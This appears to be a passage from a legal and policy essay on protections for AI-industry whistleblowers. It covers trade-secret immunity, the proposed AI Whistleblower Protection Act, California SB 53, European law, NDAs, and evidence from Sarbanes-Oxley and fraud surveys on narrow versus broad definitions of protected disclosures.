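The immunity does not cover Report A because the report concerns the lawful release of a model that helps with biological weapons, not a suspected violation of law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, AI whistleblowers may disclose trade secrets only when reporting a violation confidentially to the government or a lawyer.

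The gap is a little smaller than that suggests. The statute requires only a "suspected" violation, and the suspicion need not be correct. If the engineer thinks the company misdescribed its tests to customers, she can report possible deception and attach the results. But if the company described everything accurately, an engineer who adds a doubtful allegation of fraud is better off than one who honestly tells the agency that no law was broken. She cannot even be sure that the immunity covers her when she asks a lawyer whether to report.

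The AWPA would not fill the gap, because the U.S. Senate text bans retaliation but does not mention trade secrets. If Congress passed the bill and she sent report A to a senator, the company could keep her on the payroll, sue her for disclosing its secrets, and ask a court to order her to return every document. She could argue that the lawsuit was itself harassment that the bill forbids. But American courts are reluctant to treat a well-founded lawsuit as retaliation, because the First Amendment protects the right to go to court.

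She would probably win. The main criminal provision on trade-secret theft requires an intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner, which is hard to find in a confidential warning to an official. In a civil case, she could use the old judge-made exception, which is likely to cover information relevant to public health or safety. Kapczynski (2022) shows that the early Supreme Court decisions on trade secrets rejected claims that conflicted with the public's right to know, even though courts were then very friendly to business. The company would also struggle to prove much financial loss if the official kept the secret. But an engineer deciding whether to report would have to weigh a probable win against years of legal fees.

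### What counts as a "lawful act"

The company might also argue that it could fire her because the AWPA protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. If revealing a trade secret outside the immunity is unlawful, the company could say that the bill never protected her report. On that argument, the bill's danger test would protect only people who described a danger without revealing a trade secret.

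Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same phrase, which tribunals interpreted in a long case involving Matthew Vannoy, who ran the corporate credit card programme at the chemical company Celanese. In 2007 he complained internally about unsupported expenses and sent the Internal Revenue Service a disclosure that included 33 confidential documents. Celanese then found that he had emailed a file with 1,600 social security numbers to an account in his partner's name. It suspended and later dismissed him. The first judge ruled against him, holding that the act allowed him to report violations but not to obtain documents illegally.

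In *Vannoy v. Celanese Corporation* (2011), the U.S. Department of Labor's review board reversed that decision and ordered a hearing. According to Ellis and Weimer, under the ruling, taking confidential documents may be protected, depending on the circumstances. The board noted that nobody had brought charges against Vannoy, but Seyfarth, a law firm that advises employers, complained that the board never explained what "lawful" meant. Orrick's *SOX Gone Wild* reports that a judge at the department decided the case in Vannoy's favour in July 2013. According to the Whistleblower Law Blog's *Judge*, he found that copying and removing the documents was neither unlawful nor a valid reason for dismissal.

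Vannoy's case suggests that breaking a company's confidentiality policy does not make a report unlawful. It is weaker evidence about trade secrets. The decisions came from inside the Labor Department. Vannoy was also reporting what he thought were tax violations, so the case does not show what happens when the reported conduct is legal.

The better argument is that Congress would hardly create a danger test in the AWPA and then defeat it with the word "lawful", since almost any useful report about a frontier model will contain confidential information. A court should therefore read "lawful" as excluding crimes such as hacking, but not reports of confidential information to the recipients that the bill lists. Most courts would probably agree, but the first engineer to rely on that reading would risk her job and savings.

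### A clause to close the gap

Wilson and colleagues recommend extending the immunity to information that poses a significant risk to public welfare. An amendment to the AWPA could do this in four parts:

1. No individual is liable under federal or state trade-secret law, or for breach of any agreement or duty of confidentiality, for disclosing information in confidence to a government recipient listed in this Act, or to an attorney, if the individual reasonably believes that the disclosure is needed to report, or to seek advice about reporting, an AI violation, an AI security vulnerability, or a substantial and specific danger from artificial intelligence.
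2. A disclosure that meets these conditions is a lawful act under this Act.
3. If the individual swears that the disclosure met these conditions, the court shall dismiss the claim unless the owner of the information produces specific evidence that it did not.
4. This section does not excuse unlawful access to information, or the disclosure of classified information outside the channels that the law provides for it.

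The first part replaces "solely" with a test of need. It would no longer matter if an engineer also disliked her manager or hoped for a reward, but she could not add the company's pricing plans to a report about pathogens. This part also covers contracts, which the 2016 immunity leaves out. The second part removes the argument about lawful acts. The third adapts Menell's proposal, so that she could prove her purpose without a full trial.

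Companies would object that an employee could hand over valuable secrets about a release that turned out to be legal and harmless. That will sometimes happen, but the secrets would go only to lawyers and officials. Federal agency staff who leak trade secrets commit a crime. Disclosure to members of Congress is riskier, because the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say on the floor, and one of them could read a secret into the record. Wilson and colleagues offer a useful precedent in the federal rules on highly hazardous chemicals, which require employers to share trade secrets with people who investigate incidents or audit compliance. The employer may ask those people to sign a confidentiality agreement.

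### The European rules

Under Article 21 of the EU's whistleblower directive, an employee who reports a breach through the directive's channels is not liable for breaking a duty of secrecy if she had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing the information was necessary to reveal the breach. She can rely on this to have a lawsuit dismissed, including one over trade secrets. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless she committed a separate crime to get it. The authority that receives a trade secret may use or disclose it only as far as proper follow-up requires.

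These rules protect an employee who reports a breach better than the American ones do, but they do not help her if the danger is lawful. The EU Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 may. Under Article 5, courts must reject a trade-secret claim against someone who revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. "Wrongdoing" seems broad enough to cover the reckless release of a dangerous model, even if no statute forbids it. But Article 5 covers only trade-secret claims, so a European engineer who reported a lawful danger might be safe from a lawsuit and still be dismissed. The AWPA might leave an American engineer with the opposite problem, since it could protect her job without shielding her from the lawsuit.

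The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, protects some of these employees through the right to freedom of expression. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the court found that Moldova had violated this right by dismissing the press officer of its Prosecutor General's Office, who had given a newspaper two letters that suggested political interference in criminal cases. The court weighed six factors: whether he had another effective way to report, the public interest in the information, its authenticity, the damage to his employer, his motive, and the severity of the punishment.

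*Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) is closer to the problem of dangers that break no law. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC and gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly tax returns of multinational companies. The tax arrangements they helped expose were legal. Luxembourg's courts fined him €1,000. The Grand Chamber held by 12 votes to 5 that his conviction violated his freedom of expression. It said the public interest can extend to conduct that is lawful but reprehensible, and even to information that contributes to a debate on a matter of public concern. It also considered harm to people other than the employer, such as PwC's clients.

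This balancing would clearly favour disclosing report A confidentially to an authority, because the public interest is strong and the damage to the company is slight. If the engineer published the pathogen protocol, the harm to others would count heavily against her. Both results seem right. But the Grand Chamber ruled more than ten years after Halet passed on the documents, and an employee cannot predict how judges will weigh six factors. A fixed rule is better for confidential reports to officials, though balancing may be unavoidable when someone goes to the press.

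### Agreements that stop reports before they start

An employee who believes her NDA forbids a report may never learn that the law protects it. Wilson and colleagues quote an anonymous AI employee who knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and thought using one would have broken their confidentiality agreements. One survey answer does not show how common this belief is, but the OpenAI exit agreements of 2024 suggest such fears were reasonable.

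American law deals with these agreements in three ways. The AWPA would take the mildest, making the clause unenforceable. No contract or policy could waive the rights the bill grants. Gitau and colleagues read this as preventing a company from enforcing an NDA against someone who has made a protected disclosure. They point out that it does little for the larger group who stay silent because they think, rightly or wrongly, that their contract binds them. The company could leave the clause in every contract without penalty and would not have to tell employees that it was void.

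SB 53 goes further by forbidding the clause itself. The Institute for Law & AI criticised an early version of the bill because it covered rules and policies but not contracts. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), adds contracts, so a frontier developer may not sign or enforce one that stops a covered employee from making a protected report. It also forbids contracts that prevent reports under California's general whistleblower statute. Gantt concludes that developers cannot get around the law with broad nondisclosure or nondisparagement agreements.

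SB 53's notice requirement may be its most useful part for an employee who has not yet spoken up. The developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by writing to them at least once a year. But the law protects only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and the state's civil penalties do not apply to the law's whistleblower section. An employee can ask a court for an order against a forbidden clause, but doing so would reveal that she might want to report.

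The third approach is to penalise companies that obstruct reporting. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from communicating with the commission about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, counts as impeding. In 2015 the commission used the rule against KBR, an engineering company. KBR had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could be fired for discussing the matter without its lawyers' permission. It paid $130,000, although the commission knew of nobody the warning had stopped from reporting.

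This does the most for a silent employee, because an agency can act before she says anything and without knowing who she is. It also gives the company a reason to check its contracts. However, the rule covers only reports about securities, so it would not help with report A unless the company had misled investors.

Gitau and colleagues want to add a similar ban to the AWPA. Their draft would forbid an employer to "impede, interfere with, restrict, or discourage" protected activity, including through an agreement that an employee could reasonably understand as forbidding it. That test is right, since employees rarely have a lawyer with them when they read an agreement. But "impede" would be enough, and "discourage" is too broad because a reminder that model weights are secret might discourage someone from reporting.

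The ban on impeding reports would also need its own penalty. The AWPA's remedies, such as double back pay, are for people who have suffered retaliation, and an employee who stays silent has lost no pay. Gitau and colleagues propose civil penalties, but their draft attaches them to the bill's section on retaliation. Congress should extend them to the ban and let the Labor Department act without waiting for a complaint.

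If Congress adopted the wider immunity, it should also require employers' notices to mention dangers. The Defend Trade Secrets Act already requires employers to mention its immunity in contracts about confidential information, though an employer that leaves the notice out loses only the chance to recover extra damages and legal fees from that employee. Because the current notice refers to suspected violations of law, an AI engineer who reads it may infer that she must keep quiet about a lawful danger.

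### What report A needs to contain

Suppose the engineer who makes report A attaches the full test protocols. They contain the evaluators' questions, the prompts that got past the model's safeguards and the model's answers about a pathogen. The official needs much less than the whole file to judge whether the danger is real and decide what to do next.

| Content | Does the official need it in the first report? | Harm if it leaked |
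|---|---|---|
| Name and version of the model, date of release | Yes | Slight |
| What the tests measured and what they found | Yes | Moderate, since it tells an attacker which model to use |
| Titles, dates and locations of the test documents | Yes | Slight |
| How the evaluators ran the tests | In outline | Moderate, and the method may be a trade secret |
| Prompts that defeat the safeguards | No, only if specialists repeat the test | Severe |
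| The model's full answers | No, only if specialists check their accuracy | Severe |
| Model weights | No | Extreme |

A first report with the top three rows and an outline of the method would easily describe a substantial and specific danger. Much of that information may not be a trade secret. Wilson and colleagues suggest that a company's safety testing methods could be trade secrets, while a finding of substantial risk may not be. That seems right if keeping the finding secret mainly spares the company embarrassment, but not if the finding would show competitors how to improve their own models. An NDA usually covers information whether or not it is a trade secret, so whistleblowers need immunity either way.

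The official may still need the dangerous attachments later, because a score of 80% on a biology test means little until a specialist has checked whether the answers would work in a laboratory. Since the company has released the model, a government laboratory could run its own tests and might never need the company's files. If the model were unreleased, the files could be the only evidence. The law should therefore let the official ask for hazardous details and specify how to send them, rather than forbid employees to disclose them.

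A limit based on need has to allow for mistakes, because lawyers with months to prepare can find a page that an engineer could have left out. Under the reasonable-belief standard, she would keep her protection if she could reasonably have thought the page mattered. If not, she should lose protection for that page but not for the whole warning. A company that wanted to fire her for the warning could then claim it was firing her for disclosing the page. The AWPA's burden of proof deals with this fairly well, since the company would have to show that it would have fired someone who mishandled the same page without warning anybody.

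For hazardous details, the security of the channel matters more than the amount disclosed. The 2016 immunity applies equally to reports to any official, so an engineer who suspected a violation could send a pathogen protocol to a county office by ordinary email and still be protected, provided she sent it in confidence. A better rule would protect an initial report to any listed official but require her to send technical instructions for causing mass harm only through a secure channel, such as a designated office. Congress would have to make sure that the channel existed first, and until then the rule should require only reasonable care.

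Officials who receive reports also need rules on sharing them. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. It also tells the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before forwarding a report. The AWPA has no such provisions. The federal freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but a dangerous protocol with no commercial value might not qualify. Congress should expressly exempt such protocols.

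### Copying documents

People may not believe an engineer who only describes a test result, or the result may have disappeared by the time an investigator asks for it. The court in *Erhart v BofI* recognised this risk, according to Berger Montague (2017). It reasoned that an employer cannot make an employee liable for giving documents to the government if the law permits it, although the employee must justify his need to take them.

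Charles Erhart, the auditor, had taken files that included customers' personal data and at least one strategic plan that was probably a trade secret. He had also emailed his mother a spreadsheet of customers' social security numbers. The judge found a significant interest in enforcing Erhart's confidentiality agreement, but did not reject his whistleblower defence at that stage. According to Zuckerman Law, the judge declined to reject it because Erhart had sworn that each document related to a specific allegation he had reported and that he had properly accessed every one in the course of his work.

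In Cafasso v. General Dynamics, an employee had removed vast amounts of material, including trade secrets and documents under a secrecy order. Seyfarth reports that in 2011 the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states refused to give whistleblowers blanket protection for doing this. The two decisions are consistent, since an employee may be able to defend taking carefully selected documents but not copying a whole drive.

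An AI law should turn this into a rule an engineer can follow without a lawyer. It should protect her for copying documents if she already had access to them through her work, reasonably believes they are evidence of what she is reporting, keeps them secure, and gives them only to a lawyer or a listed official. It would not protect her for using a colleague's password or sending files to a relative.

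Employees have the most reason to copy documents when the danger they want to report is legal. An agency that suspects a violation can usually demand the company's records, so it may need only a list of document titles and locations from the employee. If the company has broken no law, the agency may have no power to demand anything, and the employee's copies may be the only evidence the government ever sees. If the agency could order the company to preserve and produce the documents named in a credible report, employees would have less need to copy them, which would also keep hazardous files off personal laptops.

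The rule should exclude model weights altogether. An official who receives report D, about weights that an outsider could steal, needs the access settings and perhaps a log of who could download the files. The engineer does not have to download the weights to prove the weakness. Doing so would create another copy for someone to steal and give the company a reason to fire her that a court might accept.

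## Evidence on how narrow and broad definitions work

Opponents of a broad definition of protected disclosures predict many weak claims and leaks, while supporters predict that a narrow definition will keep employees from reporting real dangers. AI whistleblower laws are too new to show whether either prediction is right, so most of the evidence comes from other industries.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

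*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what leads people to report wrongdoing and what deters them. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, they used interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing and what followed.

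Of the 30 whistleblowers, 57% clearly suffered retaliation, most often harassment or unjust dismissal. Including cases where the sources leave doubt raises the share to 67%. Fear of retaliation was a deterrent for at least 43%, and possibly for as many as 83%, since 12 cases were unclear. Money was a motive for 27%, while at least 87% seemed to act partly for moral reasons. But only four of the 30 reported through a process that could have paid them, so the 27% figure is a poor guide to how people act when offered a reward.

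These numbers are a good argument for banning retaliation, but they don't show how many kinds of report the ban should cover, because the study does not compare people whose reports were protected by a statute with people whose reports were not.

Everyone in the sample also spoke up eventually, so the study may understate how common fear is. Suppose 100 employees discover serious wrongdoing. Fear keeps 60 silent, and the other 40 report it, including ten who are also afraid. A study of those 40 would find fear in 25% of cases, although it affected 70% of the employees. Beri and Baker tried to reduce this problem by collecting information on colleagues who had kept quiet, but the information was too sparse and imprecise to publish. The retaliation figure may be too high, since being dismissed helps make a whistleblower famous.

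### Why Sarbanes-Oxley claimants lost

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, with its short list of protected subjects, is better evidence on narrow drafting. Moberly's 2007 study, *Unfulfilled Expectations*, analysed more than 700 Labor Department decisions from the law's early years. Employees won 13 of the 361 cases that investigators decided (3.6%) and six of the 93 that the department's judges decided on appeal (6.5%).

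The table shows the main reasons employers won, as a share of the decisions that gave an identifiable reason. Many decisions gave more than one.

| Reason the employer won | Investigators | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Employee filed too late | 18.8% | 33.8% |
| Law did not cover the employer | 15.4% | 28.9% |
| Law did not protect the report | 18.2% | 24.1% |
| Employee lacked a reasonable belief | 5.6% | 14.5% |
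| Report did not contribute to the punishment | 35.5% | 21.7% |
| Employer would have done the same anyway | 11.7% | 14.5% |

Only the last two reasons concern the facts of the retaliation. Judges relied on those alone in four of the 83 cases that employers won, so about 95% of the 83 rested at least partly on a legal ground. Investigators relied on a legal ground in about two-thirds of the cases they decided for employers. The legal grounds include missed deadlines and uncovered employers as well as the definition of a protected disclosure, which contributed to between a fifth and a quarter of employer wins. A legislature that widened the definition but kept a 90-day deadline would have helped few of the people who filed late.

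Employees also did poorly on the facts when investigators decided their cases. Where investigators got as far as deciding whether the report had caused the punishment, employees won 10.7% of the time. Before judges, they won 55.6% of what were apparently only nine cases. Moberly thinks the investigators, partly for lack of resources, misapplied a burden of proof that Congress had written to favour employees.

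The narrow definition excluded some reports that mattered to the public. In one case, an employee said that his company had retaliated against him for disclosing a release of sludge water into the groundwater. A judge dismissed the claim because the disclosure did not allege fraud or involve securities. Judges also expected employees to connect what they reported to fraud against shareholders. The Labor Department relaxed this approach in 2011, when it dropped the "definitively and specifically" standard.

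Moberly says the data cannot separate good claims from bad ones, so we don't know how many of the losing claims deserved to win. Some of the strongest may have settled. Other laws had low success rates too. Over roughly the same period, investigators found for 2.9% of nuclear workers and 9.8% of aviation workers who brought whistleblower claims. Sarbanes-Oxley's procedures were modeled on those of aviation law, so different definitions might explain part of the gap between aviation's 9.8% and Sarbanes-Oxley's 3.6%, but the workers and their complaints also differed.

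### The thousand dismissals

Advocates of broader protection also cite a figure from Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, the senators who wrote the Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower section. In an October 2010 statement in the River Cities' Reader, the senators complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of about 1,600 cases, allegedly because the employees worked for private subsidiaries of public companies.

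The senators' total is about right, but the subsidiary problem cannot explain all of the dismissals. The Center for Public Integrity's *Federal bureaucracy dismisses most Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower claims* counted 1,066 dismissals for any reason by the end of June 2010, against 25 claims upheld. In Moberly's data, which covers complaints filed up to July 2005, investigators cited the subsidiary problem in only about five of 324 employer wins. They may have cited it more often later, as judges became stricter. Gitau and colleagues are more careful than the senators and attribute "many" of the dismissals to it.

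The dispute was also about which employers the law covered, not which disclosures it protected. Congress settled most of it in 2010 by extending the act to subsidiaries. The closest parallel in AI law is SB 53's limit on which employees may report a danger. With a limit like this, a law could use the broadest possible danger test and still exclude most of a company's staff.

### Where the 40% figure comes from

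Ganz and Koch write that whistleblower protections uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. They cite a law review article, which took the numbers from a newspaper. The numbers originally come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2016), a survey in which the association's members described 2,410 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for.

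Tips first revealed 39.1% of the frauds, and internal audits first revealed 16.5%. The law review article describes these as employee tips, but customers, suppliers and others sent many of them. Employees supplied 51.5% of the tips, so their tips uncovered about 20% of the frauds (0.391 × 0.515), or somewhat more if employees also sent some of the anonymous ones. That is still more than internal audits uncovered, but the lead is much smaller than it is for all tips. The next ACFE edition gives similar totals of 40% for tips and 15% for internal audits.

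Neither edition's totals measure the effect of legal protection, because they cover only frauds that somebody discovered and do not compare places with strong and weak whistleblower laws. The employer was also the victim, so it usually had good reason to welcome the tip. An AI evaluator who objects to a release that her executives have approved is in a very different position.

The survey is more useful on reporting channels. Tips revealed 47.3% of frauds at organisations with a hotline and 28.2% at those without one. Some of that difference is probably due to size, because large organisations are much more likely to have a hotline and also have more people who might notice a fraud.

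### Better evidence

A more direct test would be to compare the number of claims before and after New York widened its law in 2022 and Illinois widened its own in 2025. Ganz and Koch recommend New York's wording but give no such count. The count would be hard to assemble because New York employees take their claims straight to court and no single agency receives them all. It would also be hard to interpret. New York's amendment also protected former employees and contractors and gave people longer to sue, so claims could have risen even if the new wording on dangers had no effect.

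California has not yet published official figures on AI reports, but SB 53 requires its Attorney General to publish anonymised information about covered employees' reports each year, starting in 2027. A large number of reports to the European Union's AI Office would show that people want its anonymous channel, but would be weaker evidence about legal protection, because many of the people reporting might be relying on anonymity instead.

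Surveys of AI staff could reach people who never reported anything. Employees expressed worry in the 2024 survey Gantt cites, but this does not show that the law silenced anyone. A useful survey would ask employees whether they had seen a specific danger and kept quiet, and whether they did so partly because they doubted the law would protect them.

### Weak claims and leaks

Employees of publicly traded companies nationwide filed about 200 retaliation claims a year under Sarbanes-Oxley in its first eight years. That number is low, but the act's narrow subject may have helped to keep it down, so it offers only limited reassurance that a danger test would not bring too many claims.

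The same record shows that a narrow definition does not stop people from filing claims outside it. Of the 418 early complaints whose subject Moberly could identify, 201 included misconduct that was either outside the act's categories or fraud in general. The definition did make such claims cheaper to reject. Judges held a hearing in only 28% of the cases they decided. Opponents of broad definitions are right that a danger test would have a cost, since more claims would probably reach a hearing and employers would pay more to defend even the cases they won.

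Agencies also have to deal with weak tips, which are different from weak retaliation claims. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects, expected about 30,000 submissions a year when it adopted its rules in 2011, according to Cadwalader's *The Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provisions* (2011). It received about 24,980 in the 2024 financial year. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the commission's whistleblower office has only 30 to 50 people to sort through them. An AI office that offered large rewards and hired too few specialists could have the same trouble. But the AWPA offers no rewards, so the commission's numbers are a poor forecast of how many tips the AWPA's danger test would bring.

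None of these studies measures how often protected reports lead to leaks. In the cases that Beri and Baker collected, Thomas Tamm, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner gave secret government information to journalists or WikiLeaks. They did so even though whistleblower law did not protect these disclosures. Three cases are too few to support a general rule, but they weaken the assumption that leaving a subject out of the law keeps it secret. In the same sample, half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisations, and at least 83% eventually reported outside them. Some might not have gone outside if an internal report had worked.

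### Reports that never arrive

The prediction that narrow laws silence people has better support, although most of it is indirect. Many people who reported feared retaliation, and that fear presumably stopped others from reporting. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, employees lost their cases when they reported subjects the law didn't cover. A lawyer who knows those decisions would have to warn clients about them, and some clients would then say nothing.

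The number of people a narrow definition deters from reporting is unknown. An employee who has never read the statute will not notice that its definition is narrow, and someone with strong moral reasons may report regardless of the law. A narrow definition probably has the most effect on careful people who take legal advice first. In AI, these may include senior researchers with a lot of equity to lose, whose reports would often be among the most useful.

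It is also easier for a legislature to discover that a definition is too broad than that it is too narrow. Published figures on claims would include the many weak ones a broad law might attract, but not the concerns of an evaluator who kept quiet about a dangerous model because the law was too narrow. This favours starting with the broader definition.

A broader definition would still leave some people silent. At least 40% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had doubted that anyone would act on what they reported, nearly as many as had feared retaliation.
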